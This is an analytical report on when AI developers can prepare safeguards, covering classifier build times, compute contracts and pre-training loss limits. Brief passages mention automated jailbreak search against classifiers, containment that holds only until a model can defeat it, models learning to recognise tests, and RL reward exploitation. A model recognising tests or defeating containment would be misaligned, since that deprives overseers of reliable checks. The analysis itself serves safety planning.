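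Laboratory trials can measure how much a model helps novices do biology work, but they are slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. The trial tested models from the middle of 2025, and its results came out more than half a year later, in February 2026. Designing a trial and recruiting participants add to that time. Money can't make a trial shorter than the work it copies, so if an attacker's project would take two months, a trial of the whole project takes at least two months.

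Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A developer that waited for a trial of its new model would delay the release by months. In practice, the results can only inform forecasts about later models.

Building a safeguard can take less time than finding out whether a model needs it. Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections when it released the model. If a rule had allowed Anthropic to start building those protections only after a conclusive test, it would have had to release the model without them or delay the release.

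### Finding and fixing software flaws

Some preparation depends on people outside the company. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, the software's maintainers need to fix them before attackers get a similar model. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of what it finds.

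*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security firm VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told maintainers about another 4,866. About 4% of the flaws that maintainers knew about were therefore marked as fixed.

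This figure makes maintainers look slower than they are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that only 2,096 flaws were waiting with maintainers in early September, so more than half of the November backlog had entered the ledger within the previous two months. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) also notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

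EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a newer count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws, or about 12%, nearly eight months after the project began. The count was 217 less than a month earlier, but some of the rise may come from better record-keeping, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only irregularly.

Human review is the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws found by models, of which staff had been able to check about 6,000 in six months. At 1,000 a month, the other 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the models found nothing more. Maintainers then have to check the reports again. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published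 reports.

A fix also protects nobody until users install it. RAND describes criminals who attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws that had become known between 2010 and 2012. A break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

A gate that required all the world's software to be secure would therefore never open. It could instead require fixes for the most serious flaws in a named list of critical programs, and proof that the main operators had installed the fixes. Anthropic plans to set a 30-day disclosure period for high-severity and critical flaws from January 2027. A deadline may make maintainers work faster, but it doesn't give them more staff, and if they miss it, disclosing the flaw may help attackers.

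### Why alignment has no known preparation time

Nobody knows an alignment method that would suffice for models much more capable than today's, so nobody can say how long one would take to develop. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that higher safety levels might need research breakthroughs to produce positive evidence that a model was safe.

The warning formula fails when a safeguard depends on a method that may never be found. If researchers think there is an 80% chance that anyone will ever find a reliable method, no length of warning can make a developer 95% sure of having one in time. Ten years' notice would still give researchers a better chance than one year's.

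A developer can schedule alignment tests, but these also have trouble keeping up. Anthropic warned in 2026 that interpretability work, which examines a model's internal workings, might not be finished before a new model's first release. In October, Anthropic retired its main alignment goal while it reconsidered which goals would be most effective. It had kept up its automated alignment assessments but had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less than it had intended. A new check on its training data had found nothing that existing reviews were missing, which may mean that the data was fine or that the check and the reviews missed the same problems.

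The time needed to build containment is more predictable. Engineers can build sealed environments, restrict a model's permissions and monitor what it does, as OpenAI did during its pauses in 2026. These measures help only as long as the model can't defeat them, so a gate against misaligned action should stay shut until there is evidence about the particular model and its containment. If the gate opened after a set number of months, a developer could pass it by waiting, without producing that evidence.

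### How to shorten preparation

Anthropic's early start on ASL-3 let it protect Opus 4 without first proving that the model was dangerous. Suppose building a safeguard early costs $20 million, and starting late would postpone release at a cost of $300 million. By the cost-loss rule, starting early is worthwhile if the chance of needing the safeguard is above 20/300, or about 7%. This assumes that the developer would postpone the release.

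If the dangerous capability never arrives, the amount wasted depends on the safeguard. Classifiers use some extra computing power and block some harmless requests, but a developer can switch them off. Anthropic reserved the right to do so if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. Ordinary security controls remain useful because they also protect trade secrets. Isolated data centres risk much more waste, because they slow researchers down every day and are expensive to convert back. Starting early on one safeguard also takes staff away from others. Anthropic postponed the first phase of its isolated-network project from May to September 2026 so that staff could speed up general security improvements.

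Reusing a safeguard saves research and much of the engineering. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use if its models become able to help expert teams make much deadlier weapons. Little is lost if they never do, because the existing system is already in use. But a defence built against novices may not stop experts. Attackers also adapt, and Anthropic does not promise any specific level of effectiveness against future ones.

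AI can do some of the work of testing safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find jailbreaks as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. It reached the goal in seven and a half months, almost three months early. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. It beat the best human attack in 23 of 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers, and matched it in the other.

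Faster testing shortens the whole schedule by a smaller proportion. If testing takes three months of a ten-month project, cutting it to two days still leaves seven months of other work. Glasswing shows the same limit, since AI found flaws faster than people could check and repair them. An automated testing system is useful even if the feared capability never arrives, so little of its cost is wasted. Timing is the greater difficulty, because the models best able to speed up the work may be the ones that need the safeguards. A developer has to decide how far to trust those models with the work.

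### Preparation times compared

The ranges below are for a developer that does not yet have the safeguard, except where the table mentions repairs.

| Safeguard or evidence | Preparation time | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against biological misuse | 7 to 20 months | Fairly well: dated stages, but from one company and with an unknown amount of waiting |
| Repairs to those classifiers | 1 to 10 days; weeks to months for deep faults | Moderately: the developer's own estimate |
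| Weight security against criminals and ordinary insiders | Up to about 20 months | Moderately: one company, whose standard became easier on the way |
| Broad security hardening | 14 months or more | Weakly: a target date, not a result |
| Weight security at level 4 | Probably more than a year | Weakly: no firm estimate, and experts disagree about what it takes |
| Weight security at level 5 | Several years, probably with government help | Well for "not yet possible", weakly for the number of years |
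| Automated search for jailbreaks | About 7 months | Well: dated start and finish, but one company |
| A mature set of dangerous-capability tests | More than a year | Weakly: one company's tests still had gaps after a year |
| Laboratory trial with novices | More than half a year from model to published results | Moderately: one large trial, and one developer's similar experience |
| Fixes for most reported flaws in open-source software | More than 8 months, plus time for users to install them | Well for the backlog, weakly for when it will clear |
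| Alignment of much more capable models | Unknown | No method is known to suffice |

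## Deciding whether to buy computing capacity

Contracts for chips, buildings and electricity determine when a developer can start training its next generation of models. They also determine how much it would cost the developer to stop later.

Much of the public detail comes from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and amended twice in November.

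### From signing to the first training run

A new data centre needs a building, electrical equipment such as transformers, a grid connection or its own power plant, and finally the chips and their memory. Developers work on several of these at once, so the slowest one determines when the data centre can open. Grid connections and large transformers can each take years. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that some of Anthropic's planned sites will generate their own electricity from gas.

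A developer that rents finished capacity doesn't order the chips, memory and power equipment itself, and its supplier may have ordered them before the developer signed. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic procures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, but lead times in individual contracts vary much more. The dates below come from that analysis, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the investment site InterCapital.

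| Anthropic contract | Signed | Begins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud | April 2026 | May 2026 | 1 month |
| Microsoft cloud | November 2025 | November 2026 | 12 months |
| Google chips supplied through Broadcom | April 2026 | 2027 | 9 to 20 months |
| Leases that had not started by June 2026 | By June 2026 | 2026 to 2028 | Up to 30 months or more |
| Further Google chips | By October 2026 | 2028 to 2031 | 14 months to 5 years |

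Amazon presumably had some of the capacity running already. Anthropic also expected to gain substantial capacity in the near term from a deal with SpaceX, which rents out its own AI data centres. Other capacity arrives late. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the chips it rents from other companies were behind schedule. A late delivery gives engineers more time to finish safeguards, but they should plan for the date in the contract.

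A forecast made at signing has to cover the wait for usable chips plus the time from the start of pre-training to first exposure. In the example schedule, RL starts three months after pre-training begins, and release comes eight months after it begins. If the chips take 12 to 18 months to arrive, the forecast has to cover 15 to 21 months to reach the start of RL and 20 to 26 months to reach release. If a site opens 30 months after signing, release is 38 months away. Engineers also need time to install and test the chips, so the real figures will be somewhat higher.

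Renting existing chips shortens how far ahead a forecast must look. If the chips are available within a month, release could follow nine months after the contract is signed. A developer would then need warning a month before signing to finish a safeguard that takes ten months to build.

Many contracts have no single forecast horizon because they supply capacity that will be used at different times. Chips that arrive in 2031 under a 2026 contract will be used to train models more than four years after signing. Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and building contracts run for 20 years and will outlast several generations of chips. Forecasting what the last of those chips will train is not a sensible way to decide on a 20-year power contract. A forecast is more useful for deciding on a chip order, which comes later and is tied more closely to a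 particular generation of models.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic's commitments came to about $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Eight days later, another amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). About half of this, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. Almost all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

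The contracts with the big cloud companies are the hardest to escape. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110.0 billion by April 2036. If it uses less than the minimum, it pays the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. It owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, but it can also cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Eastmoney's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026) reports that the later amendment raised the Microsoft commitment to $49.2 billion and the Google one to $121.6 billion.

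Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are much more flexible. They are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Either side can end them on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). At full delivery they cost about $3.1 billion a month, so Anthropic would pay roughly $9 billion during the notice period and could avoid the rest.

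About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, comes from arrangements that someone can already terminate or that depend on conditions such as the supplier securing finance, a site or regulatory approval. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027. Anthropic therefore has little room to use these exits to reduce its payments for the coming year, but much more after that.

Two of the conditional contracts are with smaller cloud companies. Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for capacity in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). The analyst Nick Patience notes that up to $44.6 billion of this depends on finance Nscale has yet to secure. The other contract, worth $34.9 billion, is with Lambda for a data centre still under development in Texas. CNA reported that deal on 31 August (*Anthropic signs US$35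 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says*, 2026). By 10 November, Lambda had missed a deadline and Anthropic had the right to cancel, although it said it had no current intention of doing so.

These exits depend on notice, late delivery, missing finance or a supplier's breach, not on what a model can do or whether its safeguards are ready. If a forecast worsened, Anthropic could use any of these exits available to it, but would still have to pay Amazon and Google.

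Anthropic already makes some purchases in stages for commercial reasons. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it secures buildings early and postpones the larger spending on chips until it knows better what it needs. The first of these data centres opened in 2026.

### Which costs should count

Money a developer has already spent on computing capacity should play no part in deciding whether to train the model, because it is gone either way. Once the developer has signed the contract, however, someone is likely to argue that it has spent too much to stop.

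Payments that a developer still owes for computing capacity matter to the decision to stop only if stopping would change them. If the developer can cancel a payment, the money saved is a reason to stop. Committing to a payment it cannot cancel makes stopping later more expensive, because it will owe the same amount whether it trains or waits.

Unavoidable payments can also bankrupt a developer that loses its revenue during a hold. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. But Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what it owes under its contracts over the following year, and its share sale in November raised about $81.3 billion more. It could afford a hold of several months, but a smaller developer with the same kind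 of contracts might not survive one.

Revenue lost because chips stand idle is a real cost of waiting, less whatever the chips can earn doing something else. Suppose a developer has paid $300 million for a cluster and owes another $600 million over the next six months. Holding back the new model for those six months would cost it $800 million in profit before the cost of the chips. It could earn $350 million by using the chips to run its existing model for customers, and save $50 million by cancelling chips that have not arrived. The hold then costs

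800 − 350 − 50 = $400 million.

If the hold would prevent a $10 billion loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss exceeds 4%. An executive who added up the money spent, the money owed and the lost profit would get $1.7 billion, and would wait until the probability reached 17%.

Lenders and suppliers also have money at stake. The research group Epoch AI describes about $35 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to support much of this debt, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stops paying. Google gives similar support to $15.2 billion of data-centre loans if Fluidstack, the company developing the sites, stops paying rent. These lenders need Anthropic's payments whatever it runs on the chips, so the payments would continue during a hold on training. If Anthropic cancelled the capacity, Broadcom or Google could have to cover the missed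 payments.

### Using training chips to serve customers

The cost of a hold depends heavily on whether the chips can be used for other work. Most chips that can train a model can also run a finished one. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to four families of chips, made by or for Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can move much of its work between them.

Anthropic's prospectus also describes demand as consistently greater than the available capacity. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude models had work slowed or blocked by usage limits in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those limits come from the plan the customer pays for, so more chips would not remove all of them.

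Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or about 27% of the total. If Anthropic moved all its computing to customers, they would have about 3.7 times as much. Revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters. If it kept growing at that pace and demand for computing grew as fast, customers would be using all of Anthropic's computing in about ten months.

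A hold on one training run would free far fewer chips, because research includes many experiments as well as the final run that produces a model. Epoch AI estimated that only a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training runs of models it released. That estimate is old, and developers have since put much more computing into RL. If a final run uses a fifth of research computing, and research uses 70% of the company's chips, holding the run would free 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of the chips. If customers were using 27%, giving them the freed chips would increase their share by about half. Anthropic's customers could absorb that increase in about three months at the same growth rate.

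Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly seven dollars for every dollar it spent on serving customers. The extra work would earn less than that average, because Anthropic would probably have to cut prices to sell much more capacity at once. Its existing models would also lose customers if rivals released better ones during the hold. Reuse therefore works best for a hold of a few months on one run, and would cover much less of the cost of a long stop to all research.

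### Whether a gate belongs here

Regulators might like a gate at this point because they would have few companies to deal with. Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for about 31% of the $895.4 billion, and SpaceX for up to another 13%. Trouble among smaller suppliers may concentrate the market further. Nvidia says it will be "disciplined and selective" in supporting them, and will commit money only once they have their own financing and working capacity. Large data centres with their own power plants are also hard to hide. At this stage, the planned model has no weights to steal and no customers who would lose access.

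A data centre can use the same chips to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. A developer's order therefore shows roughly how much computing it will have, but little about which models it will train. Refusing the order would stop useful work and might not prevent a dangerous training run, since the developer could cut back its other research to make room.

A developer could also avoid a gate on long contracts by renting at short notice. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its $9.9 billion computing bill, and paid significantly more for it than under its long contracts. A gate that covered only long contracts would therefore make computing more expensive without firmly limiting it.

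A forecast made when buying computing capacity also has to cover a longer period than one made at any later gate. Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. If AI does speed up research that much, past trends will be a poor guide to what a model will be able to do two years after a contract is signed. Preparation would also be more urgent, because safeguards may have to be ready sooner than those trends suggest.

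Rivals may buy the computing capacity that a cautious developer declines, which could increase the risk if they are less careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as ruling out any slowdown by Anthropic alone. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors. They need chips for their own AI products and could use any that Anthropic gave up. Investors probably won't hold the industry back either, since Epoch AI thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

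These objections are strong against a gate that uses a forecast to refuse purchases, but much weaker against one that sets terms for them, because a developer can buy as many chips as its rivals and still build a more secure site or place its orders in stages. A government could answer the objection about rivals by applying the same terms to every large buyer it can regulate, but it would still need a two-year forecast to justify refusing an order.

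### What a forecast could change

Anthropic already limits how much computing capacity it buys based on a revenue forecast. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. It does this so that it can pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. A developer could use a capability forecast similarly, and buy less if the chance that a model would arrive before its safeguards exceeded a stated limit.

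But buying less gains little time. At the ninefold annual growth in effective compute from Anthropic's worked example, halving the computing for a run sets the developer back by

log 2 / log 9 ≈ 0.32 years,

or just under four months. That assumes that the final run shrinks in proportion, which the developer can avoid by cutting experiments instead. Giving up half its capacity would also hurt its customers and its safety research for years.

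Changing the timing of an order is more useful, because the developer keeps the choice open while it collects evidence. Suppose it signs for a building now, orders the chips 15 months later, and receives them 15 months after that. A forecast made when the chips are ordered then has to cover the 15 months until pre-training starts, instead of 30. But chips may cost more later, and a developer that runs short may have to rent capacity at the high short-term rate. Anthropic admits that it has underestimated its needs before.

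Security is the strongest reason to use a forecast before signing. If chips take 12 to 18 months to arrive, the 30-month security project in the earlier example has to begin 9 to 15 months before the developer signs. The highest levels of weight security also require changes to the building.

Even an imprecise forecast can justify these changes. Suppose stronger isolation costs $200 million to include in the original design and $1 billion to add later, including the cost of delay. If the developer would add it when necessary, including it from the start is worthwhile when the chance of needing it exceeds 20%. A forecast of 30% to 70% is therefore precise enough to decide. If the forecast is 5% to 50%, the developer could start with only the measures that would be hardest to add later, such as separate rooms and cabling.

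A contract can also put conditions on how the developer uses the chips. It might allow the developer to serve customers and run small experiments, but forbid any training run above a stated size until the safeguards pass a test. Such a contract needs no forecast at signing because it moves the decision to the start of pre-training, when release in the example schedule is 8 months away instead of 26. The developer can earn money from the chips in the meantime.

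Someone has to check that the developer keeps to the condition, and an independent auditor would be a better choice than the cloud company. The cloud company could see roughly how many chips a job uses, but Anthropic already worries that its suppliers may learn about its business and use that knowledge to compete with it. The auditor would also need to see the capacity the developer gets from other suppliers, or the developer could run the forbidden job there.

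### A contract with a safeguard condition

Suppose a developer signs in month 0 for a building with room for two clusters. It makes a firm order for the first and pays $100 million for an option on the second, which would cost $3 billion a year. The supplier keeps the space and power available, and the developer has until month 15 to order the chips. They would arrive in month 30, and RL on the second cluster would start in month 33.

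The developer wants weight security in place by month 33. Building it takes 30 months, so work has to start in month 3. When the option to order the chips falls due in month 15, the engineers have done 12 months of work and have 18 left. The contract allows the developer to use the option only if an independent reviewer finds at least a 90% chance that the security will be ready on time. The reviewer looks at whether a prototype has withstood an attack by hired experts, whether the special hardware has firm delivery dates, and whether the remaining work fits the time left.

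If the project fails the review, the developer can pay $50 million to postpone the order by six months. Delivery then moves to month 36 and RL to month 39.

The reviewer should use the capability forecast to decide how much security to require. For example, the contract might allow a lower standard if forecasters in month 15 give the new model less than a 2% chance of reaching Critical capability. They have to look 18 months ahead, to the start of RL. If the developer had committed to everything at signing, forecasters would have had to look 33 months ahead.

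The option can save money as well. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the security will be six months late. If the developer had made a firm order for the second cluster, it would owe $1.5 billion for those six months. It could earn back $900 million by serving customers and would lose the other $600 million. Its expected loss would be 0.3 × 600 = $180 million. The option costs 100 + 0.3 × 50 = $115 million on average. Training starts on the same date under either contract, so the revenue lost by waiting is the same. If q is the chance of a six-month delay, the option is cheaper when

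100 + 50q < 600q,

which means when q is above about 18%.

If customers would pay for all the idle chips, a firm order would lose nothing and the developer would waste money on the option. A government might still prefer the option, because executives with a new cluster and a $250 million monthly bill may be tempted to start the run before the security is ready.

Lenders are likely to object if the condition applies to the whole site. Global Data Center Hub argues that the power plants can be financed because developers promise to pay for power whether or not they use it. In this example, a developer that fails the review still pays for the building, its power and the first cluster, so lenders can rely on that money. The option fee has to cover the supplier's cost of keeping the remaining space empty.

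Large investors already attach conditions to their money. Google can make $30 billion of funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), and Amazon has tied up to $20 billion of investment to milestones. An investor could add a security milestone in the same way.

When Lambda missed its deadline, its contract gave Anthropic a right to cancel, which Anthropic can choose not to use. A safeguard condition should instead prevent the developer from placing the order until the reviewer approves it. The developer and supplier both gain if the order goes ahead, so they should not be able to waive the review between themselves. A lender or regulator that would bear some of the loss could hold the right to refuse a waiver.

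## Deciding whether to start a pre-training run

Once the chips are running, the developer has to decide what to train on them. At that point, its researchers know how many chips they will use and for how long, so they know the planned computation quite precisely. They have chosen the data and the model's design, and they can use results from many smaller runs to predict the new model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. But the model doesn't exist yet, so they can't test it for dangerous abilities.

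This is also the developer's last chance to change the training data inexpensively. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, gives the example of biological sequences, such as genetic code, which may give a model abilities useful for both medicine and weapons-making. If a forecast points to a biological danger, the developer can filter out such data before the run. Removing it afterwards might require training the model again.

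### Predicting the loss from smaller runs

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They do the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results to get the loss. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A better model has a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

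When researchers keep the same methods and increase the computation, the loss usually follows a simple curve:

L(C) = E + kC^(−a).

Here C is the computation and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the run, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find E, k and a by fitting the curve to small runs.

Suppose runs of 1, 10 and 100 units of computation have losses of 1.300, 1.140 and 1.012. The first tenfold increase cut the loss by 0.160 and the second by 0.128, which is 80% as much. If each further cut is 80% of the one before, the next two are 0.102 and 0.082, and a run of 10,000 units should have a loss of about 0.828. The fitted curve has E = 0.5 and a ≈ 0.097.

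Such forecasts work because the loss is an average over so many tokens that lucky and unlucky guesses largely cancel out. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The forecast is reliable only if the big run behaves like the small ones, so researchers have to redo the small runs if they change the training method or the mix of data.

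### Why the loss does not show which abilities will appear

A dangerous ability may help a model predict only a tiny part of the text. Suppose that predicting one in every 10,000 tokens depends on understanding how to exploit software flaws, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The model has learned a great deal about exploiting flaws, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.0004.

Long tasks can also become possible suddenly. If a cyberattack takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37%. A steady improvement in the loss could produce that jump, but no one could predict from the loss forecast when it would happen.

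OpenAI used smaller models to predict how well GPT-4 would do on some simple programming problems, but conceded in its report that other abilities were hard to predict. On one task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A developer can fit similar curves to its own tests of dangerous abilities, as long as the small models sometimes succeed. If they all score zero, researchers have to break the task into easier parts and guess how success on the parts will combine.

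### OpenAI's loss history

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures that it had previously kept private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most training methods harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of learning to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare their models' perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He acknowledges that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

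The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. The probability that a model typically gives the correct token rose from 37% to 47% between these two points.

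Between those two points, the loss fell slowly at first and then much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training done after pre-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

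A forecaster who extended the old trend at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 2.7 years, but at 0.156 a year it takes under five months. The scaling formula predicts what a given method will achieve with a given amount of computation, but not when researchers will find a better method or when executives will buy more chips. By the day a run starts, the developer has settled the method and the amount of computation, so its forecast of the loss should be much better than one made when it signed the compute contract.

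Part of the acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation. Either way, the steeper line covers less than a year, which is too short a period to support a long-range projection.

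### The 0.68 to 0.70 window and the proposed limits

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and the main methods of checking their alignment to get worse. According to Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), Pachocki thinks breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

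The window is extrapolated from recent progress at one company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also gave no probability and named no particular ability, so a committee could not use his statement to decide whether a model needs a cyber safeguard or a biological one. The statement is still a reason to test more widely than usual if a developer predicts a loss of 0.69.

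Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

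Such a limit could work as a gate before training because the developer can predict the loss in advance, but the rule would have to account for uncertainty in the prediction. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and researchers predict 0.71, with a standard error of 0.02. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model has a 31% chance of crossing the limit. A rule that only forbids crossing 0.70 would still let the developer start the run. The rule should also set the highest acceptable chance of crossing, or require the developer to stop when the measured loss reaches 0.70.

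### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but saw serious problems with using it as a limit.

Companies measure loss on different text and in different units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one company divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their models' losses per token are 0.76 and 0.63,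 and the second model appears to have passed Pachocki's window already.

Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would put the companies' losses in the same units, and OpenAI staff, replying to an objection from Davidmanheim, said such adjustments are not hard. But some code is easier to predict than other code, so the companies would also need a common test text. An independent body would have to keep that text secret, because a model that had seen it in training would score too well.

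The loss also doesn't reflect what happens in RL. The figures below come from Kaplan's reply, as reported by The Rupture Brief, Lorica and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article. The scores are from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
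| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It would also have treated GPT-4o and o3 alike, despite the 22-point difference between them. This is strong evidence that a high predicted loss does not prove a model will be harmless.

Companies could also game the limit. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays about as capable, with almost no downside. Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agrees that a company could easily game it by deliberately worsening the score on a particular text. An auditor who knew which small runs the developer had used for its forecast could look for a suspicious change of method.

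Kaplan still worries that limiting only pre-training would lead companies to do more RL, which may be more dangerous. In RL, a model can learn to earn its reward in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies can't replace pre-training with RL efficiently. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from RL than from pre-training. But the amount of information a model learns is a poor guide to how useful the training is, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows. A company that had plenty of chips but wasn't allowed to lower its pre-training loss would still have good reason to use them for RL.

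In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. An ability otherwise due in six months would then arrive in about eleven and a half months, or in eight at the upper end of the interval. A safeguard that takes ten months to build would be ready in time only in the first case. Ivanov warns that the estimate may not apply to the leading companies, especially if they put all their effort into later training.

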